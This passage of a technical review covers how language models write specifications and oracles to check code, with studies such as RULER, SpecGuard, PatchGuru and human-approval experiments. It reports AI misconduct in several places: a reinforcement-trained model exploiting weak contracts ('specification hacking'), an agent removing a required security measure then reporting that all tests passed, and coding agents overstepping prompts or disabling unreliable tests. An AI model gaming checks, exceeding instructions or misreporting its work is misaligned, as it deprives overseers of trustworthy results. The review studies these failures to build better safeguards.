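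The probability that a passing program is correct also depends on what share of correct programs pass. If half of all programs were correct, 87% of those that passed with GPT-5.5's specifications would be correct, but only 61% of those that passed with GPT-5.4-mini's. With either model's specifications, most correct programs would fail.

The classes are less certain than the verdicts. The rule for "correct" sets no limit on how many right answers a specification may reject, so one that rejected everything would qualify. Also, 42% of GPT-5.5's valid specifications were classed as "other", often because they were too complex for the tool, and some of those may be good.

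The distinction between misled and weak specifications is also odd. If Frama-C has proved a contract, the program should satisfy it on every input that the precondition allows. A postcondition that copied the bug exactly would then accept every such run, and the rules would class it as weak. The runs that break a proved contract probably involve inputs that its precondition excludes, which is a different fault from copying the bug. People who classified 150 of the specifications by hand found 48 misled and 27 weak, and their labels agreed moderately well with the automatic ones. But false approvals made up half of their sample, compared with about a tenth of the full set, so it is a poor guide to the true ratio. The total number of false approvals doesn't depend on how they are divided between misled and weak.

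### Repeated repair

Most systems that revise specifications with a verifier's help stop when the code passes, which is the wrong signal if the code may be faulty. Wang and colleagues therefore built RULER, which works in two stages:

1. The model works out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement, without seeing the code.
2. It sees the code and writes the full contract. Frama-C checks the contract, and a model acting as judge decides whether to revise it, for up to three rounds. The judge may stop even though the code has failed, if it thinks that the contract matches the requirement.

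The separation in the first stage made little difference by itself, although it ought to stop the model from copying the bug. Across the three models, the number of faulty programs with a correct specification rose from 676 to 680, and the number of correct programs that passed fell from 277 to 248.

The revisions helped more, raising the first figure to 799 and the second to 364. However, most of the gain on faulty programs seems to come from repairing syntax. The number of valid specifications for these programs rose from 1,730 to 2,205, while the share of them classed as correct fell from 39% to 36%.

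GPT-5.5 had slightly fewer correct specifications after the revisions (251) than before (256). The number peaked after the first round and then fell. A failed proof is a reason to fix the contract when the code is right, but when the code is wrong, it may lead the model to replace a good contract with one that the faulty code satisfies. The judge was supposed to prevent this, but it had to recognise a faithful specification, which is difficult for the models.

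### Reasoning about the code in ordinary language

Wang and colleagues also compared their formal specifications with *HoarePrompt* (2025), a method that imitates a verifier in ordinary language. A model extracts a description of the valid inputs from the requirement. It then describes what must be true after each piece of the program, for example that the total is now above 1,000 and the price is 15% lower. Finally, a model reads the code with these descriptions added and judges whether it meets the requirement.

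The table shows how often each method accepted a program. Wang and colleagues ran HoarePrompt on 557 of the 1,403 programs because of its cost, while the figures for formal specifications cover all of them.

| Method and model | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HoarePrompt, GPT-5.4-mini | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| HoarePrompt, GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 6.4% |
| HoarePrompt, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78.5% | 24.9% |
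| Formal specification, GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Formal specification, GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% |
| Formal specification, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% |

The published comparison makes formal specifications look much worse, because it counts a faulty program as accepted unless its specification was classed as correct, even if Frama-C failed the program. The figures above count only programs that Frama-C passed.

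HoarePrompt still performed much better overall. Formal specifications accepted fewer faulty programs, but they also rejected at least three-quarters of the correct ones. Acceptance by HoarePrompt was also stronger evidence that a program was correct. With GPT-5.5, it accepted correct programs about 14 times as often as faulty ones, compared with about 7 times for formal specifications. A model can evidently recognise many faults that it can't yet express in a provable contract.

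It is less clear that the step-by-step descriptions explain this result. Wang and colleagues did not test a model that only reads the requirement and the code, and GPT-5.5 might do well at that. A version of HoarePrompt that works through loops in more detail did worse, accepting 34.5% of faulty programs with GPT-5.5. Depending on the model, HoarePrompt also used four to eight times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as writing a single formal specification. Its verdict is still a model's opinion, which nobody can check mechanically.

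All these results come from short contest programs with unusually precise requirements. Issues in real projects are vaguer and the code around them is more complicated, so the same models would probably do worse there. However, the one-quarter figure is not an upper limit for current systems. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, and in the main experiment they gave each model one attempt and no tools. Agarwal and colleagues' strongest agents, which could run a verifier on their drafts and had no faulty code to mislead them, succeeded on more than half of their contest problems.

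### Training a model to satisfy specifications

The faulty programs in these studies came from people who were trying to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a specification. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If that program is a verifier, training favours code that satisfies the specification, whether or not it does what the task's author wanted.

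Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write code from a description and a fixed contract in Dafny. Code that Dafny could verify scored 1, and code that only compiled scored 0.1. The model scored 0 if it changed the contract or told Dafny to skip the proof. Its average score on tasks kept out of training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

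Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that much of the apparent progress did not come from solving the problems. Some contracts were so weak that trivial code satisfied them, and the model had learned to write such code. Other contracts included a function that already calculated the answer, so the model only had to call it. Tan calls both patterns specification hacking. They are equally bad for training, since the model doesn't learn to solve the problem. But only the first kind of contract is a bad standard for judging code, because a program that gets the right answer from an existing function is still correct.

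The verifier worked properly throughout, and the safeguards against tampering couldn't help because the model had not changed the contracts. The remedy was to remove bad tasks. Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. When Tan repeated the training on them, the average score peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

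This drop doesn't measure how much of the earlier score came from hacking, because the second set drew on more sources, left out the easiest tasks and used a different answer format. Five tasks are also too few to show how common the problem was. In a later run, a larger model with up to four attempts per task produced verified code for 31.1% of held-out tasks, but Tan warns that too much had changed for a clean comparison. The filter also relies on a model to recognise a faithful specification. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this reliably even for its own specifications.

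The experiment shows a limit of scores based on mutations or ordinary mistakes. Such a score estimates how often wrong code will pass, but that rate can rise when training rewards passing, because the model can learn to exploit gaps that few programmers would hit by accident. A coding agent that can read the specification and retry until its patch passes may face a milder version of the same pressure, although Tan didn't test this.

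### Finding faulty tasks in advance

Another approach is to look for faults in a task before any model works on it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) does this for tests that contradict the task's description. An agent can't satisfy both the test and the description, and agents often respond by cheating. In one of the paper's examples, an agent removed a security measure that the description required it to keep, then reported that all the tests passed.

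SpecGuard uses three agents, which write in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs:

1. The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a specification that can run.
2. The second translates the tests, with instructions not to correct them.
3. The third connects the two by feeding each test's input to the specification and comparing the result with what the test expects.

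If a test disagrees with the specification, Lean can produce a certificate that no program can satisfy both. In a Django task about printing years with four digits, a corrupted test required "001" for the year 1. The specification requires the year to be padded to "0001", so Lean confirmed the conflict.

Withholding the tests from the first agent serves the same purpose as the first stage of RULER, because a specification written from a corrupted test would repeat the test's error. A certificate still depends on both translations being faithful, which Lean can't check.

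Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and compared SpecGuard with a judge that took a majority vote of five model opinions. Both methods used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Result | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% (51.1% with a certificate) | 60.2% |
| Conflict missed, task declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on the original task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

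SpecGuard found slightly fewer conflicts than the judge, but when it missed one it usually returned "inconclusive", whereas the judge rated the task sound. Holding back the inconclusive tasks along with the flagged ones would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also hold back about 24% of the sound tasks. Claude Fable 5 did better, finding 72.8% of conflicts with false alarms on 4.0% of the original tasks. Of 22 real conflicts from GitHub projects, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol found nine, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve.

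In a manual check of 60 certificates, 52 rested on faithful translations, two on weak ones and six on spurious ones. One of the 60 concerned a matplotlib task with a real conflict, but its proof would have succeeded regardless of the test's expected result. All 60 came from tasks on which SpecGuard had correctly found a conflict, so the check is weak evidence about the specifications it writes in general. On 187 simpler exercises, Lean proved 180 of SpecGuard's specifications equivalent to human-written ones. This suggests that newer models can formalise a small, clearly described function very well when no faulty code interferes.

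Since SpecGuard runs before any agent starts, it could in principle screen tasks for training, but Biyani and Dvijotham don't test this use. It also wouldn't find the weak contracts that Tan's model exploited. A test or contract that is too weak doesn't contradict the description, so SpecGuard would have no conflict to prove.

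## Use on real software projects

Contest problems state exactly what a program must do. In a working project, the requirement may be spread over a pull request (a patch submitted for review, with a description) and an older issue, and nobody has written down most of what the program should keep doing. But the old version of the code still runs, so a specification can be limited to what the patch should change, and a checking program can run both versions to test whether the patch meets it.

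*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to Cadar and colleagues, who proposed "patch specifications" in 2023. A patch specification states formally how the new version should relate to the old one on every input. They are hard to construct, so people have usually written them by hand. PatchGuru has a language model write a more limited form, called a patch oracle, which combines assertions about the two versions with particular inputs to try.

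### How PatchGuru checks a pull request

Suppose a function returns whatever number it receives, and a patch should make it return that number plus 1. By mistake, the new version adds 2. The patch oracle might be

new(x) = old(x) + 1, for x = 1, 2 and 3.

For x = 1, the old version returns 1 and the new one returns 3, so the assertion fails. For a real pull request, the process has five steps:

1. Collect the evidence. PatchGuru takes the title, description, commit messages and discussion, and follows any links to issues. A model discards whatever has no bearing on the change.
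2. Write the assertions. The model uses this material and the surrounding code to write assertions about behaviour that should stay the same, behaviour that should change and behaviour that is entirely new. It also chooses the inputs.
3. Run both versions. PatchGuru puts the old and new functions into one program and runs them with the assertions. If the program crashes because of an error in the model's code, the model repairs it.
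4. Extend the assertions. If they all hold, the model makes them more general, adds unusual inputs and runs the program again.
5. Review the failures. If an assertion about the new version fails, a model decides whether the patch or the assertion is wrong. It corrects a faulty assertion, but reports a faulty patch to the developers along with the program that exposed it.

Only the reviewing model receives the list of code changes. The prompts for writing and extending the assertions don't include it, which should make the changes less likely to distort the specification.

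One of the pull requests concerns Marshmallow, a Python library that checks and converts data. Its description says little more than that file addresses need special handling because the host name is optional. The linked issue contains the actual complaint, which is that Marshmallow rejects addresses such as file:///var/storage/somefile.zip. From this, the model wrote three assertions:

- Both versions accept an ordinary valid address and return it unchanged.
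- Both versions reject an invalid address.
- The old version rejects a file address without a host name, and the new version accepts it.

All three assertions held. The model then extended the third assertion to an address starting with FILE:/// in capitals, which the new version rejected. The reviewing model classified this as contradicting the purpose of the patch, so PatchGuru reported a bug that nobody had noticed before.

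Neither the description nor the issue mentions capital letters. By convention, capitalization makes no difference in that part of an address, and the model evidently applied this general knowledge. An extracted specification can therefore be more complete than the issue, but a model may also add requirements that nobody wants.

### What PatchGuru found

Le-Cong and colleagues ran PatchGuru with GPT-5-mini on 400 recent pull requests, 100 each from Marshmallow, the machine-learning library Keras, the data-analysis library Pandas and the scientific library SciPy. The projects had already merged all 400, so any bug in them had got past both the tests and the human reviewers.

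PatchGuru produced a working oracle for 336 of the pull requests and raised 39 warnings. Le-Cong and colleagues judged 24 of these to be true findings, meaning that the patch did not do what its authors had said it would. Seven came from wrong descriptions of correct behaviour, and the other 17 were bugs in the code, 12 of them previously unknown. The maintainers confirmed all 12 and have fixed 11. So 44% of the warnings pointed to code that needed fixing. That figure is more useful for deciding whether to block a patch than the 62% that also counts faulty descriptions.

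One of the bugs was in a Keras patch for handling incomplete batches of data. The new version had silently begun to accept a mask (a marker of which data to ignore) whose length didn't match the data, while PatchGuru had asserted that both versions should raise an error. A Pandas patch was supposed to add something at each end of an output, so the model asserted that the new output without its first and last elements should equal the old one. The assertion held for one type of text but not for another. This requirement would be awkward to express without referring to the old version.

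Each pull request took 8.9 minutes and cost $0.07 on average. That comes to about $28 for all 400, or a little over $2 per new bug, not counting the time people spent sorting the warnings.

The table compares PatchGuru with two reduced versions of itself and with Testora, an earlier tool that also uses the text of pull requests.

| Method | Warnings | True findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
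| PatchGuru | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| PatchGuru without extending the assertions | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| PatchGuru without reviewing the failures | 195 | About 25 | 13% |
| Testora | 22 | 7 | 32% |

Testora generates tests, runs them on the code before and after the patch, and uses a model to judge whether any difference in the results was intended. It doesn't write down what the patch should do. It missed the Marshmallow bug because both versions reject the address in capitals, so the results didn't differ. But Testora found five bugs that PatchGuru missed.

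Le-Cong and colleagues also tried the review feature of OpenAI's Codex, again with GPT-5-mini. On the 24 pull requests where PatchGuru had found a problem, Codex raised 23 warnings and found 12 of the problems. This comparison favours PatchGuru because the sample consists of its successes. On 40 pull requests chosen at random from the rest, Codex again raised 23 warnings, two of which identified real bugs.

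PatchGuru had missed both bugs. If Codex did equally well on all 376 remaining pull requests, it would find about 19 bugs there and 31 overall, more than PatchGuru found, but would raise about 240 warnings. Two bugs are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that PatchGuru misses many bugs and that its main advantage is raising fewer false alarms.

### How good the assertions were

PatchGuru relies heavily on its review step to filter out false warnings. Without that step, it would have raised 195 warnings, roughly seven in eight of them false. So when an assertion fails, the assertion is usually at fault, and a project that blocked every patch that failed its oracle would mostly block good patches.

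The review may also discard some real bugs. Le-Cong and colleagues examined 20 of the 156 warnings it had rejected and found that one was correct. They estimate that PatchGuru lost about one true finding overall because of the review, but applying the rate of one in 20 to all 156 would give about eight. The sample is too small to show which estimate is closer.

Of the 15 false alarms that remained after the review, eight came from unrealistic inputs. The model had either invented a crude substitute for another part of the program or used a value that earlier code would never have passed to the function. A suitable precondition would have excluded these inputs. Only three false alarms came from incorrect assertions, and in two of those the model had identified the behavior the developers wanted but rejected it. For example, the developers wanted Pandas to display an empty frozenset, a set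 that can't change, as "frozenset({})", but the model's assertion required "frozenset()".

Anthropic describes a related project in which an agent infers general rules from a library's code and documentation, then searches for inputs that break them. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in NumPy, SciPy, Pandas and other Python projects. To avoid sending maintainers false reports, staff first reviewed every potential bug, using a more laborious process than they would for their own code.

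The oracles did better in mutation testing. Le-Cong and colleagues introduced small errors into the new versions of the functions. The oracles caught 70% of the errors, the developers' tests caught 58%, and the two together caught 81%. Since the combined score is well above either alone, the oracles seem to check behaviour that the developers' tests don't cover. For SciPy, the developers' tests would run on only 29 of the pull requests.

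### One function and a trusted old version

PatchGuru handles only pull requests that change exactly one function, and Le-Cong and colleagues left all others out of the experiment. Extending it to pull requests that change several functions would require a model of how those functions affect one another and the code they depend on. An oracle for one function also can't show that a patch is missing a change elsewhere, like the one to the summary page in the earlier example about common elements.

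PatchGuru also treats the old version as correct except where the pull request describes it as wrong. If an assertion about the old version fails, PatchGuru treats the assertion as a mistake and has the model correct it. This prevents many false alarms, because models often get existing behaviour wrong.

However, it can turn an old bug into a requirement. Suppose the shop from the previous section already has the "> 1,000" mistake in its discount code, and a pull request changes only how the function rounds prices. The model writes an assertion that both versions should discount an order of exactly 1,000. The old version doesn't, so the model rewrites the assertion to match the code. In the resulting oracle, such an order gets no discount. If the project kept that assertion, a later patch that fixed the bug would fail the check.

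An AI agent that writes a patch often writes its description too, so both may reflect the same misreading of the issue. The linked issue is safer evidence of what the patch should do because somebody wrote it before the patch existed.

### Judging the patch against the request

Spotify uses coding agents to update thousands of software components. According to Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the most serious failure is a patch that passes the automated checks but does the wrong thing, because such patches are hard to spot when reviewing changes to so many components.

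Spotify's system first formats and builds the code and runs the tests. A model acting as judge then checks whether the patch matches the original prompt. No model extracts a specification before this check. The engineers added the judge because some agents did more than the prompt asked, such as restructuring code or switching off unreliable tests.

Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected the agent's work in about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in about half of those. The judge most often rejected work because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge when it published these figures, so they don't show how many rejections were right or how many bad patches the judge let through.

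Checking the patch directly against the prompt avoids extraction errors. It works well for faults such as unrequested changes, which are usually visible from the prompt and the patch alone. However, it leaves no written specification for a maintainer to dispute or the project to reuse.

### A specification of 55 pages

An extracted specification can also be far longer than the request. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, a case report from August 2026, concerns an application with 717,725 lines of TypeScript in 3,648 files. Much of its code relied on a panel staying open while an AI request was running in it. The author wanted the model's answer to continue after the user closed the panel, and to reappear with nothing lost or repeated when the user reopened it.

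The author described this in a prompt of about 20 lines and left the rest to AICode, a coding agent that the author had built. The work went through four stages:

1. The agent read the code and wrote a 55-page specification. It then audited the specification against the code 14 times, correcting the mistakes it found.
2. It made the whole change at once.
3. It compiled and tested the result, and repaired what failed.
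4. It audited the new code against the specification, which it could no longer change. It stopped after 17 audits, when two in a row had found nothing.

The 31 audits led to 201 corrections before any person ran the program. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody reviewed the code. The author then used the application in about 31 sessions and saw no bugs.

The report shows that an agent can make a change of this size using a specification it wrote itself, and that the result can work well enough for daily use. It doesn't show how often this would succeed. The author chose the task, built the agent and judged the outcome, but didn't run the agent without a specification for comparison, so the success may have come more from the repeated auditing than from the specification. The author has published the specification and over 1,500 pages of logs so that others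 can examine the process, and suggests that someone else test the agent.

The audits also measured the code's agreement with a specification that contained decisions nobody had asked for. For example, when a user reopens the panel, the application has to set it up, replay the text already written and show new text as it arrives. The prompt doesn't specify the order of these steps, so the agent chose one and wrote it down. If the choice was wrong, all 17 audits of the code would have enforced it. When a reader asked about such choices, the author admitted to not knowing whether the agent had picked the right one.

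Manual use is also a weak test for faults that depend on timing. A fault that appears in one session out of ten has only about a 4% chance of not appearing in 31 independent sessions (0.9³¹ ≈ 0.04), but for a fault that appears in one session out of fifty, that chance is more than 50%.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, avoided most of these decisions by proving properties that existing tests implied. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The journalist Tom Smith writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz.

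OSS-Fuzz is a Google project for fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test is a short program that passes each input to one entry point of a library. It doesn't need a list of expected outputs, because a crash is a fault in any library, but it can try only some of the possible inputs.

Claude turned these tests into formal specifications. A specification for an image decoder might be that no file within certain limits can make the decoder read or write outside its own memory. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report on the study, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total and a typical proof at about 600,000. Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody has to read them, but someone still has to read the specifications to know what Claude proved.

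The work exposed bugs that years of testing had missed:

- In a decompression program, a counter could fall below its minimum and cause the program to write outside its memory.
- An image decoder had a bug that appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.
- Another program could read outside its memory after a particular sequence of file operations.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
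- A logic error made it possible to get around a restriction on loading files.

A proof can catch bugs that fuzzing would probably miss. The image-decoder bug is one example, because a fuzzer is unlikely to try inputs that large. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

The proofs concern the instructions that a processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler having translated the source code correctly. But they cover only instructions for RISC-V, one family of processors. Compiling the same library for a different kind of processor produces different instructions, which would need their own proofs. РБК-Украина reports that the work is also limited to single-threaded programs that include all their library code, running in a model of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that verified software can still have bugs, since each proof covers only the properties, inputs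 and assumptions it names.

The larger limitation is that a specification about memory doesn't establish that a program does its job. A decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy one. Ruling out memory faults is still valuable, because they are among the most dangerous bugs, and memory safety is easier to specify because almost everyone wants the same guarantees. Judging whether a patch resolves an issue requires a statement of what that particular program should do, which a fuzz test seldom contains. Several start-ups hope to verify ordinary applications with AI, but Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how the application should behave.

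### Two gaps that a proof checker can't close

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) generalize this objection in *The proof is in the spec*, a response to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to describe one of the company's software packages in Lean, and a few short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and welcome the method as a way of finding more. They deny that it shows the remaining code is correct, because a model wrote the specification, the proof and the formal description of the program.

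The first gap is between the program and its formal description. A model that translates TypeScript into Lean may leave out an error case, and a proof about the translation won't reveal the omission. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test from the SysMoBench benchmark in which Claude had to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, the descriptions in the benchmark scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real code.

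Tolmach and Klaus recommend doing the translation with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules and that people can verify once and reuse. An easier check is to run the formal description and the real program on the same generated inputs and compare the results. Anthropic and Theorem largely avoided the gap between the description and the real program by working on compiled code, although their proofs still rely on models of the processor and of Linux.

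The second gap, between the specification and what people want, is the requirement gap described earlier. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a benchmark of translations into Lean. The original statement, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, was deliberately false, since the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translating model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean will accept a proof that 3ˣ⁺² = 51 follows. The impossible preconditions that Houdini kept in its contracts have the same effect.

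Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in arguing that specifications still need experts. But much of their evidence comes from other researchers, and the studies of empty and weak contracts described earlier support their argument. Their objection is strongest when one model writes everything and nobody reviews the description or the specification. It is weaker against PatchGuru, which runs the real functions, although PatchGuru's assertions can still misstate the intent.

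Even a proof about the right program covers only part of what runs. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. As quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory faults in the application code. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

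### Finding the rule and checking it

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes an experiment showing that it is much harder for a model to work out what a program should do than to check a rule it is given. The paper defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with a program's implicit rules. Such bugs seldom cause a crash, so fuzzing usually misses them.

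The test used 21 known bugs from the database SQLite and from three libraries that handle images or compressed data. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code. In half of the trials it had to infer the rules from the code, and in the other half the researchers told it which rule applied. It could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, and it succeeded if one of them produced different results in the faulty and repaired versions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the number of bugs found in three runs:

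| Method | Model infers the rule | Researchers supply the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal proofs of correctness | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

A fourth method used symbolic execution, which analyses many possible inputs at once by treating them as unknowns. It found no bugs when the model had to infer the rule. When the model was given the rule, it found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic-execution engine confirmed only two of them.

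The model could find nearly every bug by reasoning in ordinary language when it had the right rule, but missed about half of them or more without it. This difference probably overstates the value of a good specification, because the researchers gave the model the exact rule that the bug violated and so also told it where to look. A complete specification of SQLite would contain many rules, and the model would have to check them all.

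A model does not always need a written rule to find bugs. Agentic code review also found previously unknown bugs, including one in Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could let unverified firmware run. Newer models found more of the 21 known bugs without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Some of that progress may come from memory. When asked about the bugs without being shown any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten disclosed through 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine newer bugs that no model recognised, compared with ten of the other twelve bugs.

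## Studies of people who read and approve specifications

Anthropic's researchers could give the model the right rule because they already knew the bugs. On a working project, a model would write the rule and a person would have to decide whether it is right. Supporters of written specifications often assume that people can do this, but few have checked. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed people can readily interpret specifications in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. None had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

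### Asking about one case at a time

TiCoder, the Microsoft Research tool that asks users to approve candidate tests, never shows the user a general rule. It first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which tried it only with simulated users. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, later tried it with people. It works in five steps:

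1. A model writes a set of candidate programs for the request and a set of tests, each pairing an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly and asks the user whether the proposed output is right.
4. The user answers yes, no or "undefined", which means that the program need not handle that input.
5. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards the programs that pass. "Undefined" removes nothing. TiCoder then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs.

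If p programs pass a test and f fail it, the test scores

min(p, f) ÷ max(p, f).

An even split scores 1, and either answer then removes half of the programs. A test on which all the programs agree scores 0.

Lahiri's shared-elements example has two tests:

- common([1,2,3], [2,3,4]) gives [2,3].
- common([1,2,2], [2,2,3]) gives [2,2].

Suppose the model has written five programs. Two return each shared element once, two keep the repeats, and one mistakenly returns everything in either list. Four programs pass the test with [2,3] and one fails, so that test scores 1/4. Only the two that keep repeats pass the test with [2,2] and three fail, so it scores 2/3 and TiCoder asks the user about it first. The user says no, so TiCoder discards the two programs that keep repeats. It then asks about [2,3], the user says yes, and TiCoder discards the program that returns everything. Both remaining programs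 return each shared element once.

TiCoder's highest-scoring question can still be useless. In one exercise, that question was about a test with an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed the test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed, but TiCoder leaves crashes out of the score. The reference solution also crashed on an empty list, so the correct answer was "undefined", which gave TiCoder no information.

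A more serious weakness is that TiCoder ranks tests by how much the programs disagree on them. If all the programs misread the request in the same way, every test scores 0. The user may still see a test that exposes the misreading, but only by chance.

### Fifteen programmers and three exercises

Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 Python programmers three small exercises: checking that a text consists of two runs of lower-case letters joined by an underscore, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and finding the largest product of an increasing run of numbers. Each exercise came with one correct program and four faulty ones that GPT-3.5 had written. Participants had 15 minutes to say which program was right, if any.

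Each participant used a different assistant for each exercise. The plain assistant showed all five programs. The yes-or-no assistant asked whether two tests were right and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The fill-in assistant showed the inputs from the same two tests, and participants had to supply the outputs.

| | Plain | Yes or no | Fill in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
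| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

The increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the increase to 64% was not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the reported load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

Each percentage comes from only about 15 judgements. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the original paper lists nine of the 15 as academics. The researchers chose tests that would remove one or two faulty programs, so the study doesn't show how often TiCoder finds a useful question. Removing programs also made the choice easier, but this explains only a small part of the gain, because a random choice would be right 20% of the time with five programs and 25–33% with three or four. The tests probably also helped people understand the exercise.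 One participant using the plain assistant struggled to ask what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant until they made up an example.

Participants sometimes got the examples wrong. For the list [1,2,4,6], the smallest missing number is 0, because the exercise counts from 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. However, in the underscore exercise, everyone using the yes-or-no assistant rejected a test that wrongly accepted "Hello_world".

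A wrong answer is costly because TiCoder then discards all the correct programs. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore recommend letting users skip a question.

They also ran TiCoder on two sets of exercises with a simulated user that never made mistakes. On one set of 427, GPT-4-32k's top-ranked program was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. When the prompt instead included all of the benchmark's own tests, the program was right 81% of the time. One well-chosen example can evidently help about as much as a whole set of tests. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on such small exercises, so TiCoder would have less to correct.

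### Approving a general rule

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can judge a whole specification. They showed 62 participants positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team won by fetching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each position came with a specification in signal temporal logic that restricted the blue team's plans. It might require blue to reach the flag within a certain number of steps.

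Participants had to decide whether blue would win under every plan that the specification allowed. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or that it was invalid because some permitted plan would lose. After instructions and practice questions, each participant judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

On average, the participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

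Most of the participants' answers were right on valid specifications, but most were wrong on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan instead of considering all the plans. A specification that allows a losing plan is incomplete, so people had particular trouble spotting the kind of fault that lets bad patches through.

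Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (0.28), but scores varied a lot among the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar. Those participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Unfamiliar symbols can't explain all the difficulty, since people did no better when the specification was in English.

Most participants in this experiment were new to both the task and the notation, whereas maintainers reviewing code know their project and can run tests. A postcondition for a single function is also usually easier to think about than a series of moves. But the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and everyone knew exactly what counted as winning, while the purpose of a software issue is often less clear. The 45% figure therefore doesn't apply to software, although people reviewing software specifications may also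 tend to approve them.

### Checking conditions against Java code

*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar pattern in an experiment on real code. Thirty students each received one of three Java classes, which handled a stack, a matrix and a polynomial. Each class came with between 84 and 127 conditions that Daikon had generated from running programs, and the students marked each condition as correct or incorrect.

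Students misjudged, on average, 9–32% of the correct conditions and 26–59% of the incorrect ones, depending on the group and the class whose conditions they were judging. Staats and colleagues found no strong link between a student's accuracy and their experience or grades, and no evidence that students did better on simpler classes.

The students were told to assume that the code was right and judge only whether each condition matched it, so they didn't have to work out what anyone wanted the code to do. Comparing a condition with a vague issue would presumably be harder. But the students worked on paper and had roughly half a minute per condition, so a reviewer with more time and a computer might do better.

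Experts make this kind of mistake too. Lahiri reports that automatic checks found three mislabelled specifications in the dataset that included the common-elements contract.

### Ratings of clarity

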